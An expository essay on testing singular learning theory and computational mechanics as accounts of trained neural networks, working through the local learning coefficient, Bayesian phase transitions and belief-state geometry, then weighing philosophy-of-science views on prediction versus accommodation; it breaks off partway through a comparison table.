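# Advance prediction and after-the-fact fitting in singular learning theory and computational mechanics research on neural networks

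## The two theories and what they say about trained networks

Singular learning theory and computational mechanics are two mathematical theories for describing the internal structure of neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network does well on a set of examples, but it doesn't explain how the finished network works inside. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory as a branch of Bayesian statistics. It describes a network through the geometry of the loss, the number that measures how badly the network fits its data. Computational mechanics began in physics as a study of the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. Researchers use it to work out, starting from the data, what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of.

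A few groups do most of the research that applies these theories to neural networks. The main group in singular learning theory has been Timaeus, a research organisation that reported, after its first four months, a close collaboration with Daniel Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne. Murfet later gave up a tenured post and became Timaeus's head of research. In June 2026, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that Timaeus researchers and members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team had formed a nonprofit called Sequent, which has since renamed itself Resolution. The main group in computational mechanics is Simplex, whose founders, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, explained their approach in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (Filan, 2024). Simplex now works within the Astera Institute, whose *AI Safety* page calls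 Simplex the institute's largest effort towards a scientific understanding of intelligence.

Researchers in both programs report that experiments have confirmed their theory. The strength of this evidence depends on what the theory implied before anyone ran the experiment, and in both cases the theorems do not cover the networks that people actually train.

### Why neural networks are singular

Bayesian learning does not pick out one setting of the weights. It begins with a prior φ(w), a distribution that says how plausible each setting w is before any data arrive, and revises it. After n training examples the revised distribution, the posterior, is proportional to

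exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w).

Here Lₙ(w) is the average loss on the n examples, where the loss on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the right answer. The exponential is therefore the probability that this network assigns to the whole dataset. As n grows, weights that fit the data badly lose posterior probability exponentially fast.

Classical statistics describes how the posterior behaves in regular models, which meet two conditions. Different parameters must give different probability distributions, and even an infinitesimal change in the parameters must change the distribution. (Formally, the second condition is that the Fisher information matrix is positive definite.) As data accumulates, the posterior of a regular model settles into an ever narrower bell shape around the best parameter.

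Neural networks break both conditions. A ReLU neuron passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so doubling the neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives another example. If one column of a weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the preceding matrix can take any values, because the result is multiplied by zero. A model whose parameters can vary in these ways without changing its function is singular.

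In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet told Filan that the ReLU scaling symmetry is the boring part, since it holds more or less everywhere in weight space. The theory depends on differences across weight space in how freely the weights can change without changing the network's output. A network that solves its task with three neurons and ignores a fourth has freedom that a network using all four lacks, and this difference affects the posterior.

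### Measuring degeneracy: the local learning coefficient

To put a number on the slack, start at a local minimum of the loss and ask how much of the surrounding weight space has a loss within some small tolerance ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and in the simplest case it shrinks in proportion to ε raised to a power λ. That power is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted from a global quantity of Watanabe's. (In general a power of log(1/ε) also multiplies the volume.)

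Lau and colleagues illustrate the idea with two losses in two variables. For w₁² + w₂², a round bowl, the volume is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes, the volume is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the first volume is 0.0001 and the second is 0.1, up to constants. The theory calls a solution simpler when its LLC is lower, meaning that good settings are far more plentiful near the minimum. Halving an already small tolerance requires about λ extra bits of precision in the weights.

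Murfet's rule of thumb for the easiest cases is that if the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of D squares, the local learning coefficient (LLC) is D/2. For a regular model with d parameters, the sum has d squares, so the LLC is d/2. If a model has ten parameters but its loss involves only eight squares, the loss doesn't change along two directions, and the LLC is 4.

### Free energy and the switch between regions

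Suppose the weight space divides into regions, each containing a different kind of solution. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight, so the region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. Watanabe's central theorem says how free energy behaves when n is large. To leading order,

Fₙ ≈ nL + λ log n,

where Fₙ is the free energy of the region after n training examples, L is the lowest loss that any weights in the region achieve, λ is the LLC at that lowest point, and log is the natural logarithm.

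A rough argument shows where the two terms come from. Within a region, only weights whose loss lies within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much, since the exponential in the posterior suppresses the rest. By the definition of the LLC, those weights fill a volume of about n^(−λ), and the exponential is about exp(−nL) at each of them. Multiplying that volume by exp(−nL) and taking minus the logarithm gives the formula. The first term penalises poor fit and grows in proportion to n, while the second penalises complexity and grows only as log n. With enough data, differences in fit therefore always outweigh differences in complexity.

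In a made-up example, the simple region has a loss of 0.30 and an LLC of 5, and the complex region has a loss of 0.20 and an LLC of 15.

| Training examples n | Free energy, simple region | Free energy, complex region | Posterior prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.0 | 89.1 | simple |
| 400 | 150.0 | 169.9 | simple |
| 647 | 226.5 | 226.5 | neither |
| 1,000 | 334.5 | 303.6 | complex |
| 5,000 | 1,542.6 | 1,127.8 | complex |

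At 100 examples the posterior favours the simple region, even though that region fits worse, and at 1,000 it favours the complex one. The change is abrupt because free energy is a logarithm, so modest differences in it correspond to large odds. The posterior favours the simple region by about twenty to one at 612 examples and the complex region by about twenty to one at 682. A jump like this from one region to another as the number of samples grows is called a Bayesian phase transition. It would not happen if the two regions had equal loss. Wang and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning* that among solutions with equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC, and its advantage keeps growing with n.

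The short formula omits a term in log log n, another term that stays bounded as n grows, and differences in how much prior weight regions start with. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) combines all of these into one constant per region. In the example above, adding a constant of 5 to the complex region's free energy would move the switch from 647 examples to about 706. The theorem also concerns the limit of large n, while a phase transition happens at a finite n. Chen and colleagues call this a fundamental tension and concede that theory alone may not settle whether the formula is valid in a given range. Murfet likewise told Filan that the formula gives reason to expect phase transitions, but that the unknown terms could in principle prevent them.

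### Estimating the coefficient in a real network

For a few small or specially structured models mathematicians can calculate λ exactly. For everything else researchers use the estimator of Lau and colleagues, which probes the neighbourhood of the trained weights with noise. The procedure takes the finished network and resumes something like training, with two changes. At every step it adds random Gaussian noise to the weights, and a spring-like force pulls them back towards where they started. (The sampler is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD.) The weights wander, and the procedure records the loss at each place they visit. The estimate is

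λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained weights), with β = 1/log n.

The factor β is an inverse temperature that makes the sampler range more widely than it would under the true posterior. The estimate comes out low if the solution is degenerate, because the noise mostly pushes the weights along directions in which the loss hardly changes, and high if almost every direction is steep. The researcher has to choose the step size, the strength of the spring, the number of steps and how many early steps to discard, and the estimate can depend on those choices. Lau and colleagues checked the method against exact values for deep linear networks. Where no exact value exists, they advise comparing estimates between similar networks rather than trusting the absolute number.

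### The first bridging assumption: from posteriors to gradient descent

Everything so far concerns Bayesian learning, but researchers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD repeatedly adjusts a single setting of the weights to reduce the loss, each time using the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples. The theory describes how a distribution over all possible weights changes as the dataset grows, whereas SGD changes one setting as the number of steps grows, often over a fixed dataset. To apply the Bayesian results to SGD, a researcher has to assume that SGD tends to find the solutions the posterior favours, or at least passes through them in a similar order.

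In support of the assumption, *Math for AI safety* cites work by Khan and Rue that derives SGD and many other optimisers as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) links SGD to the posterior more directly. It argues that with small steps and small batches, SGD behaves like the noisy diffusion that the LLC estimator uses, and the long-run distribution of that diffusion is a version of the posterior. The batches must be uniform random samples, far smaller than the dataset, and the pattern of noise in the gradient must change only slowly across weight space. Even then, the match holds only at equilibrium, and a training run may end before reaching it.

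The case against is mostly the lack of a proof. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect local search methods such as SGD to prefer singular solutions. Chen and colleagues write that Bayesian transitions and the sudden changes seen in training have no necessary relation. The posterior can shift between two distant regions because it covers both at once, while SGD has to move from one to the other and may be blocked by high loss in between. They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which every transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two regions, but a Bayesian transition need not occur in training. A training transition in which the loss and the LLC both fell would contradict this hypothesis, because both terms of the formula would then favor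 the new region at every n and, ignoring constants, there would be no corresponding Bayesian transition.

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, but researchers often measure it partway through training, when the weights may be near a saddle, a point from which the loss still decreases in some directions. Levine treats the right definition at a saddle as an open problem. In practice, according to *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), researchers treat the neighbourhood of the weights at each moment of training as one of the competing regions of a Bayesian model.

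Researchers who rely on this assumption acknowledge that it is unproven. Wang and Murfet say that the correspondence between SGD and the posterior "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the theory only conjecturally related to the stages seen in SGD training. Watanabe's theorem is mathematical and needs no experiment to confirm it, so an experiment on a network trained by SGD largely tests whether the correspondence holds.

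### Computational mechanics: what a predictor has to know

Computational mechanics studies what an observer must remember about a sequence's past to predict its future as well as possible. Its applications to neural networks start with data generated by a hidden Markov model that the experimenter knows completely. This model is a machine with a set of states that an observer never sees. At each step it moves at random from one state to another and emits a token, a single visible symbol such as 0 or 1. A table T(x) for each token x describes the machine. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j.

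An observer who knows the tables can still be unsure which state the machine is in. The observer's belief state η is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, given the tokens so far. When a new token x arrives, Bayes' rule turns η into a new belief state:

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1).

The product ηT(x) multiplies the belief in each state by the chance of emitting x from there, and moves the result to wherever the machine would go next. The 1 in the denominator stands for a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of that product's entries. This sum is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to one.

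*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the method with a machine small enough to work through by hand. The Zero-One-Random process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states. From S₀ it always emits 0 and moves to S₁. From S₁ it always emits 1 and moves to S_R. From S_R it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S₀. The table T(1) therefore has two non-zero entries, a 1 from S₁ to S_R and a ½ from S_R to S₀. T(0) also has two, a 1 from S₀ to S₁ and a ½ from S_R to S₀.

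An observer who arrives at an unknown moment should assign probability ⅓ to each state, which gives the belief state (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) in the order S₀, S₁, S_R. If the first token is a 1, the machine cannot have been in S₀, which never emits a 1. All of the ⅓ on S₁ moves to S_R, and half of the ⅓ on S_R moves to S₀. The result is (⅙, 0, ⅓), which sums to ½, and dividing by ½ gives the new belief state (⅓, 0, ⅔).

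If the second token is also a 1, only S_R could have emitted it. The product is (⅓, 0, 0), which becomes the belief state (1, 0, 0) after division. The observer now knows the machine is in S₀ and will know its state at every later step. If the second token is a 0, either S₀ or S_R could have emitted it. The product is (⅓, ⅓, 0) and the new belief state is (½, ½, 0), so the observer needs at least one more token to identify the state.

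Each belief state is a list of three numbers that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty about one state and the centre for complete ignorance. A point's distance from each side gives the probability of the state at the opposite corner. With N hidden states, the triangle becomes an (N − 1)-dimensional simplex. The arrangement of all the belief states an observer can reach is the belief state geometry. For Zero-One-Random it has seven points: the centre, the three corners, and three points along the sides. The machine needs only three states to generate the sequence, but an observer who starts predicting it at an unknown moment can be in any of seven belief states. Some other three-state machines have infinitely many belief states, which form a fractal, and Shai and colleagues used one of these machines for their main experiment. Simplex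 (2025) stresses that such a shape comes from updating beliefs about the machine, and that it appears in neither the tokens nor the machine itself.

A predictor needs to track more than the odds for the next token. The belief state (½, ½, 0) gives even odds on the next token, and so does certainty that the machine is in S_R. If that token is a 0, an observer who was certain of S_R expects another 0, because the machine has returned to S₀. An observer who started from (½, ½, 0) now knows that the machine is in S₁ and expects a 1. A predictor that merged the two belief states because they give the same next-token odds could not predict the token after next.

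### The second bridging assumption: from belief states to activations

This argument makes the theory applicable to neural networks. If a network trained only to predict the next token does so as well as possible at every position, it must keep track of distinctions that matter only for later tokens. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem to this effect for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a single internal state forward. Under the theorem, that state must contain everything about the past that helps to predict the whole future.

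Their experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer can access all the earlier positions in its input, so it has no single state through which information about the past must pass. At each position it carries a residual stream, a vector that passes through the layers and is updated by each layer adding to it. Shai and colleagues say the implication is much less obvious for transformers. They instead hypothesize that the necessary information is present somewhere across the layers of the residual stream at each position.

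Shai and colleagues also test for more than the presence of belief state information. They use linear regression to find a fixed linear map, plus a constant, from the residual stream to the belief state. If one such map works for every input, a flat slice through the network's activations contains a copy of the belief state geometry, which can be plotted. A network can contain the information without storing it linearly, just as an encrypted message still contains its text. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It perfectly solves a related prediction task, in which every third bit is a logical combination of the two random bits before it, but it does not represent the belief states linearly. Optimal prediction therefore does not require linear storage. The claim that trained transformers store belief states linearly is an additional hypothesis about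 what SGD finds, and the theory of prediction gives no reason to expect it.

Three smaller issues also complicate testing the theorem on a trained network. The theory does not specify which layer to measure. Distinctions that do not matter for predicting the very next token may disappear before the last layer, so an experimenter may have to search several layers or join them. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequence of tokens, each with its own simplex, and Shai and colleagues argue for using the smallest. Finally, the theorem describes a perfect predictor, which a trained network only approximates.

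## What separates a prediction from an accommodation, and why it might matter

Both theories leave choices to the experimenter, such as which layer to search for belief states and how to set the sampler that estimates the LLC. An experimenter who makes these choices after seeing the results may unintentionally make the theory fit them. Philosophers of science call such a fit an accommodation, and disagree about whether it supports a theory less than a successful prediction does. Predictivists think it does. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, counts Leibniz, Huygens and Popper among them, and Mill and Keynes among their opponents.

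*State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus 2013) opens its survey of the debate with three imaginary scientists. The first derives a result from her theory, runs the experiment and gets that result. The second collects evidence and then alters her theory to fit it. The third does the same in secret, then publicly predicts that the same evidence will appear, which it does. Most people would call the third scientist dishonest. But if predictions deserve no more weight than accommodations, her lie doesn't affect how well the evidence supports her theory, and it is hard to see what she gained by lying.

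### What makes a result new

Karl Popper held that an observation that agrees with a theory should count in its favor only if the prediction was risky, meaning that people would have expected something else without the theory. He and Imre Lakatos treated a result as novel if nobody knew it when the theorist constructed the theory. This temporal sense of novelty makes a theory's support depend on whether the theory or the observation came first. If an astronomer had made the same observation a year earlier, before the theory existed, the theory would have had less support.

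Elie Zahar, and later Gardner and John Worrall, judged novelty instead by how the theorist used the result. A result has use-novelty if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if everybody already knew about it. Alan Musgrave proposed that a result is novel if the best existing rival theory does not imply it.

Mercury's orbit shows how these senses differ. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory implies. Astronomers knew this decades before Einstein completed general relativity, which accounts for the discrepancy.

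| Sense of novelty | Condition | Mercury's perihelion |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Nobody knew the result when the theorist constructed the theory | Not novel |
| Use | The theorist did not use the result to construct the theory | Novel, if Einstein did not use it |
| Relative to rivals | The best rival theory does not imply the result | Novel |

Most philosophers now prefer use-novelty. The reason, according to Dellsén's *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (2025), is that whatever makes a prediction valuable is equally present when the data already existed but played no part in constructing the theory. But it is hard to check whether a theorist used the data. Zahar maintained that Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit to construct general relativity, and Earman and Glymour disputed this. Dates are easier to establish, and nobody can build a theory around a result that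 does not yet exist, so a dated document can settle a question that otherwise depends on the theorist's memory.

### Free parameters

Critics of use-novelty object that a theorist's intentions are irrelevant to whether the theory is true. Worrall came to treat the theorist's history as only a sign of something in the theory's logic. In his account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a theory has a core claim to which scientists attach more specific claims. The core usually leaves some quantities open, called free parameters. If scientists need a result to set a free parameter, that result supports the completed theory only if something else supports the core.

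Worrall's example is the wave theory of light. Its core claim is that light is a periodic disturbance in an elastic medium, which leaves open the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. To find the wavelength, a physicist shines the lamp through two narrow slits and measures the bright and dark fringes on a screen. Near the centre of the pattern,

fringe spacing = wavelength × distance to the screen / distance between the slits.

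With slits 0.5 mm apart and a screen 1 m away, a fringe spacing of 1.18 mm gives a wavelength of 590 nanometres. With that wavelength, the wave theory fits the spacing exactly, but it would have fitted a spacing of 1.40 mm just as well with a wavelength of 700 nanometres. The size of the spacing is therefore no evidence that light is a wave.

Once the physicist has the wavelength, the theory implies that in a different experiment, with a single slit 0.1 mm wide, the first dark band should lie 5.9 mm from the centre. The physicist has nothing left to adjust, so a measurement of 5.9 mm supports both the wavelength and the core claim. Even in the two-slit experiment, the physicist needs only one pair of neighbouring fringes to set the wavelength. The core claim then implies the same spacing for the next pair, and adjusting the wavelength alone cannot make the theory agree with twenty independent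 measurements.

Some results follow from a theory's core claim with almost nothing to adjust. If the Earth and the planets circle the Sun, as Copernicus claimed, the planets should sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, because the observer is moving too. Ptolemy's followers, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add an extra circle to a planet's path and adjust it until it matched what they saw. The same ancient observation therefore supported Copernicus's core claim unconditionally and Ptolemy's only conditionally. Worrall's test is whether a theorist needs the result to arrive at the theory. If the theorist used the result without needing it, it supports the theory just as strongly.

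### Repairs to a theory in trouble

A theorist with an unwelcome result can also add a new assumption. Lakatos described a research programme as a hard core of claims that researchers hold on to, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they change when results go against them. He did not object to such changes in themselves. He called a programme theoretically progressive if each new version implies some new and unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if experiments then confirm such facts. If the changes never imply anything new, the programme is not progressive in either sense.

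Worrall contrasts two repairs to theories. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied, Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Astronomers could look for the planet, and they found Neptune. When fossils conflicted with the belief that God created the universe in 4004 BC, Gosse assumed that God had created the rocks with the fossils already inside them, which no observation could check. Popper called a hypothesis ad hoc if a theorist introduces it to explain one difficulty and nobody can test it independently. Zahar added two milder forms: a repair with new consequences that no test has yet confirmed, and a repair that goes against the spirit of the research programme.

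In both research programs, the bridging assumptions belong to the protective belt. Suppose a researcher fails to find the belief states in a transformer's last layer and proposes that the earlier layers hold them. This is only a patch unless the researcher also works out which distinctions between belief states the last layer should lose, because they do not affect the next token, and then finds that it has lost exactly those. In that case the proposal is a productive change to the theory.

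### The case against extra weight

John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientists should put much stress on them. John Maynard Keynes tried to explain why they impress anyone. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, such as a broader theory, while a hypothesis invented to fit the data often has no such backing. If both fit, the one with independent reasons is better supported, and people wrongly credit the timing. Keynes held that if the early hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it early adds nothing to its support.

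This argument works best when everyone can see and weigh the independent reasons. In practice, some reasons may be hard to state or hard for outsiders to judge, and then the history of a hypothesis is evidence about them. Maher makes a similar point against the more formal objection that the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E depends only on H and E, so it cannot matter when anyone learned E. Maher accepts the premise but denies that the conclusion follows, since a careful reasoner can also consider the fact that someone predicted E.

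Some predictivists went much further and claimed that data used to build a theory cannot support it at all. Ronald Giere argued that such data could not have refuted the theory. Howson (1990), in *Fitting your theory to the facts*, answered with the example of an urn that contains an unknown proportion of black tickets. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets, replacing each one, and 620 are black. The obvious hypothesis is that 62% of the tickets are black, give or take 3 percentage points. The draws plainly support this hypothesis, even though the person used them to build it.

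Dellsén adds that Giere's view leads to absurd results. Suppose a theory has predicted a long list of data, and a scientist then modifies it to fit one more item while keeping the rest. If accommodated data give a theory no support, the improved theory has none, even from the data the original theory predicted.

Howson's urn example refutes the extreme view, but it depends on a background model that nobody doubts, in which the urn has a fixed proportion of black tickets and each draw is independent. The draws measure that proportion but do little to test the model. In Worrall's terms, the support is conditional on the model, and here the condition is met. The condition is much harder to meet for a theory of neural networks, because the experiments are supposed to establish whether the theory applies to trained networks at all.

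Howson also showed how the ordinary rules of probability can favor a theory that predicts a result over one fitted to it, without any special rule about prediction. Suppose two theories each start with a probability of 0.1. One implies the result outright. The other has a free parameter with ten equally likely values, only one of which gives the result. Setting the parameter to that value makes the second theory much more specific, so its starting probability is only 0.01. Both theories now imply the result, so the result cannot change the ratio between their probabilities, and the first remains ten times as probable as the second. The fitted theory has this disadvantage no matter who set the parameter or when.

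### What success shows about a method

Maher's case for predictivism begins with a coin that seems normal. In one version of the experiment, a subject watches 99 flips, recites the results and adds that the 100th flip will be heads. In the other, the subject predicts all 100 results before the first flip, and the first 99 predictions are correct. Both subjects assert the same 100 results, and the same 99 have come true. Yet the people Maher asked put the chance of heads on the last flip at about even in the first version and close to one in the second.

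Let T be the full list of 100 results, E the first 99, and O the statement that the subject knew E before giving T. The predictivist claim is then

P(T | E and not O) > P(T | E and O).

Maher derives a version of this inequality from Bayes' rule by considering the subject's method. In the simplest case, the method is either completely reliable or no better than guessing. A guesser gets 99 flips right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. Even someone who initially gave a reliable method a one-in-a-billion chance should favour it by about 6 × 10²⁰ to one after 99 correct predictions. Reciting 99 known results would leave that chance at one in a billion, because anyone can do it.

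The size of the advantage depends on how much people initially trusted the method. If m is the initial probability that the method is reliable, Hudson gives the chance that the last flip agrees with the subject after a recital as roughly m + ½(1 − m). This is about 0.5 when m is close to zero, so successful prediction makes a great difference, but it is 0.95 when m is 0.9, so prediction can add at most 0.05. The bridging assumptions remain unproven, so researchers in both programs have something to gain from successful predictions.

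Maher's derivation also fails if the choice between predicting and accommodating is informative. He imagines an experimenter who knows all the flips in advance and asks for a prediction only when the 100th was tails. A subject who predicted the first 99 flips correctly and then predicts heads for the 100th would probably be wrong.

Selective reporting can do similar damage. If 1,000 people each guess ten flips, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%, and a report that mentions only that person will look like strong evidence of a method for predicting flips. Syrjänen (2022) similarly argues in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* that because many scientists compete to produce successful theories over long periods, some theories will make impressive predictions whether or not they are true.

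Marc Lange tested Maher's explanation by changing the sequence of coin flips. If the 99 flips alternate between tails and heads, the person who watched them and the person who predicted them seem about equally likely to be right about the next one. Lange concluded that prediction matters mainly as a sign that the parts of a hypothesis belong together. In a random-looking list, confirming one item gives no reason to believe the next, unless some unseen connection explains how the person came up with the list. When a theorist publishes a derivation, readers can see what connects its consequences, so they have less need to know whether it came before or after the data.

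Maher's historical example is Dmitri Mendeleyev, who left gaps in his periodic table and in 1871 described three undiscovered elements that would fill them. After chemists found one of these, gallium, their confidence in the other two rose sharply. Maher argues that a table based on 63 elements is hardly better supported than one based on 62, so the chemists must have been responding to the successful prediction. Historians have since studied the case in detail, but Douglas and Magnus conclude that it remains unclear how much chemists were persuaded by the predictions and how much by the table's orderly account of known elements.

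Roger White compares a theorist to an archer who may or may not be aiming reliably at the truth. That a theory implies a particular result is a matter of logic and needs no explanation, but the theorist's choice of a theory with that implication does. If the theorist designed the theory to imply the result, that explains the choice. If not, the choice is some evidence that the theorist has a reliable way of choosing theories. White thinks this evidence would keep some value even for a fully informed scientist, because nobody can see directly how reliable their own instruments and standards of evidence are. Like Maher's argument, White's supports a theory only by supporting the method that produced it, so a research group's track record matters as well as any single successful prediction.

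### Fudging and overfitting

Peter Lipton argued that accommodation is dangerous because theorists feel pressure to make their theory fit the data. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. When they learned that some materials gain weight as they burn, some defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. This conflicted with everything else known about matter, so people could see the flaw without knowing how the defenders had arrived at the proposal. Lipton's argument matters when the flaw is harder to see, particularly for the theorist who introduced it. In neural network experiments, much of the freedom to make a result fit comes from choosing how to measure it, and readers may see only the final settings.

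Dellsén points out that making a prediction can also tempt researchers to distort the data to confirm it, whereas researchers who have yet to form a hypothesis can simply fit one to the data they get. The distortion need not be deliberate. After René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation called N-rays in 1903, more than forty French scientists reported seeing an effect that did not exist.

Dellsén concludes that accommodated data deserve slightly more trust, other things being equal. Suppose a hypothesis would have a probability of 0.8 if the data were accurate and 0.2 if they were not. Its probability is then 0.77 with 95% confidence in the data and 0.71 with 85% confidence. Dellsén does not deny that prediction has advantages too, and the argument depends on the scientist having no favoured hypothesis when collecting the data. This is seldom true in these two programs, where researchers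 usually have a theory before they train the network, which gives them a result to aim for, and have settings they can adjust.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a more exact account of what can go wrong. Real data contain noise, and a curve that follows the noise too closely will predict new data badly. This is overfitting. Suppose the true relation is y = x and random errors of about 0.3 produce the values 0.3, 0.8, 2.4, 2.7 and 4.2 at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Anyone can draw a fourth-degree polynomial through all five points exactly. To compare it with simpler curves, Hitchcock and Sober use a score due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike,

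score = log Pr(data | best curve of that type) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. A higher score means better expected accuracy on new data. The scores below assume normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 and leave out a constant that all the curves share.

| Type of curve | k | Sum of squared errors | Score | Value at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal line | 1 | 9.79 | −55.4 | 2.1 |
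| Sloping line | 2 | 0.38 | −4.1 | 5.0 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 5 | 0 | −5.0 | 14.3 |

The polynomial fits the five points perfectly but predicts 14.3 for the next one, whose true value is 5. The sloping line fits a little less well, but it has the best score and predicts the next point correctly.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor bases her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before proposing hers. If other scientists can calculate the scores of both theories, they don't need to know how each was developed. If they can't, Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit, and they have no such sign for Annie.

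Douglas and Magnus note that this argument covers only the step from raw data to a pattern. It does not show that prediction helps in getting from the pattern to a theory that explains it. Akaike's penalty also counts parameters, which is a poor measure of complexity for the singular models Watanabe studied.

*What is overfitting* (2021) discusses benign overfitting, in which a machine learning model fits noisy training data exactly and still does well on new data. But whether a network has overfitted its training data is a separate question from whether a researcher has overfitted an explanation to the network. When a researcher looks for belief states, the linear map from activations to the simplex can overfit, because a wide residual stream gives it many coefficients to adjust. Testing the map on fresh inputs guards against this, but not against choosing the layer by how well each one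 did on those same inputs.

Syrjänen accepts that fudging and overfitting are real problems but finds that they give prediction only a modest advantage, which a larger body of accommodated evidence can often outweigh. Syrjänen would drop novelty as a criterion and judge a theory by what it logically implies, including how specific and how broad those implications are.

### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo focuses on the quality of the test rather than the history of the hypothesis. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008), she says that a hypothesis passes a severe test when the data fit it and the test was very likely to produce a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. A new prediction often meets the second condition, but she had already argued in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) that a prediction can be new without being severely tested, and vice versa.

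In Mayo's example, a class has three students, with test scores of 1,150, 1,200 and 1,310, and their teacher calculates that the class average is 1,220. The teacher built this hypothesis entirely from the data, but it has still passed as severe a test as possible, because it would not fit the scores if the class average were anything else.

Giere's argument against accommodated data works only if the teacher's average would have fitted the scores whether or not it was correct. That is false, and Giere confuses it with the true claim that the teacher would have found a fitting average whatever the scores were. The hypothesis is also only about this class, and the same three scores would be a poor test of any claim about students elsewhere.

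Other ways of building a hypothesis from data fall far short of Mayo's standard. Suppose researchers compare breast-fed and bottle-fed children on twenty traits and report only the most striking difference, which would arise by chance 5% of the time in a single comparison. If there are no real differences and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty looks this striking is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Mayo therefore puts the test's severity at about 0.36, instead of the 0.95 it would have been if the researchers had chosen that trait in advance.

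It is even worse to answer every contrary result with a new auxiliary hypothesis. A theorist who does this can never conclude that the theory is false, so the resulting fit is almost no evidence of whether it is true.

Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo needs one definition of severity for the good cases and another for the bad ones. In their example, Marsha measures her desk with a tape and concludes that it is 150 cm wide, to within a centimetre. She would have arrived at a width that fit her measurement whatever the desk's size, which seems to make the test worthless. Mayo replied that the relevant probability is that of Marsha's procedure producing a false width, which is small. Severity always depends on the whole procedure, including how the researcher arrived at the hypothesis. The procedure behind the twenty comparisons, unlike Marsha's, often produces false conclusions.

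The same reasoning distinguishes two claims a researcher might base on an LLC estimate. If the sampler is reliable, the estimate severely tests a claim about the network's LLC, just as the tape tests a claim about the desk. But if the researcher keeps changing the sampler's step size until the estimate matches a theoretical value, the match is a poor test of the theory, because this search might well have produced a match even if the theory were wrong.

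### Five classes of result

The sodium lamp can illustrate five kinds of result that researchers might report in support of a theory. If a physicist publishes the figure of 5.9 mm for the single-slit experiment in January and a laboratory measures it in March, the result is a dated prediction. If the calculation and the measurement first appear in the same paper, and the calculation does not use the measurement, the result is an undated derivation. If the physicist takes the wavelength from the two-slit spacing, the agreement between that wavelength and the spacing is a conditional fit. If the physicist sees an odd pattern and then works out an account of it, the account is a later explanation. A pattern that the apparatus reveals but the theory did not imply is an unpredicted finding.

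The arguments for and against predictivism have different consequences for each class. In the table, the column on prior reasons follows Keynes and Howson, and the column on reliable methods follows Maher and White. The column on fudging and overfitting follows Lipton, and Hitchcock and Sober. The last two columns apply Worrall's account of core claims and Mayo's account of severity.

| Class | Prior reasons | Reliable methods | Fudging and overfitting | Core claims | Severity |
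|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated prediction | The date adds nothing to the reasons behind the derivation | Supports the method, if the failures are also on record | Nobody could fit the theory to the result, but tuning the measurement is still possible | Supports the core if the theory left no parameter open | High if the result was unlikely without the theory |
| Undated derivation | Same weight as a dated prediction | Same support, less a discount for the chance that the result guided the derivation | Readers have to check the derivation for hidden choices | Supports the core if the derivation does not need the result | Depends on how many derivations the theorist tried |
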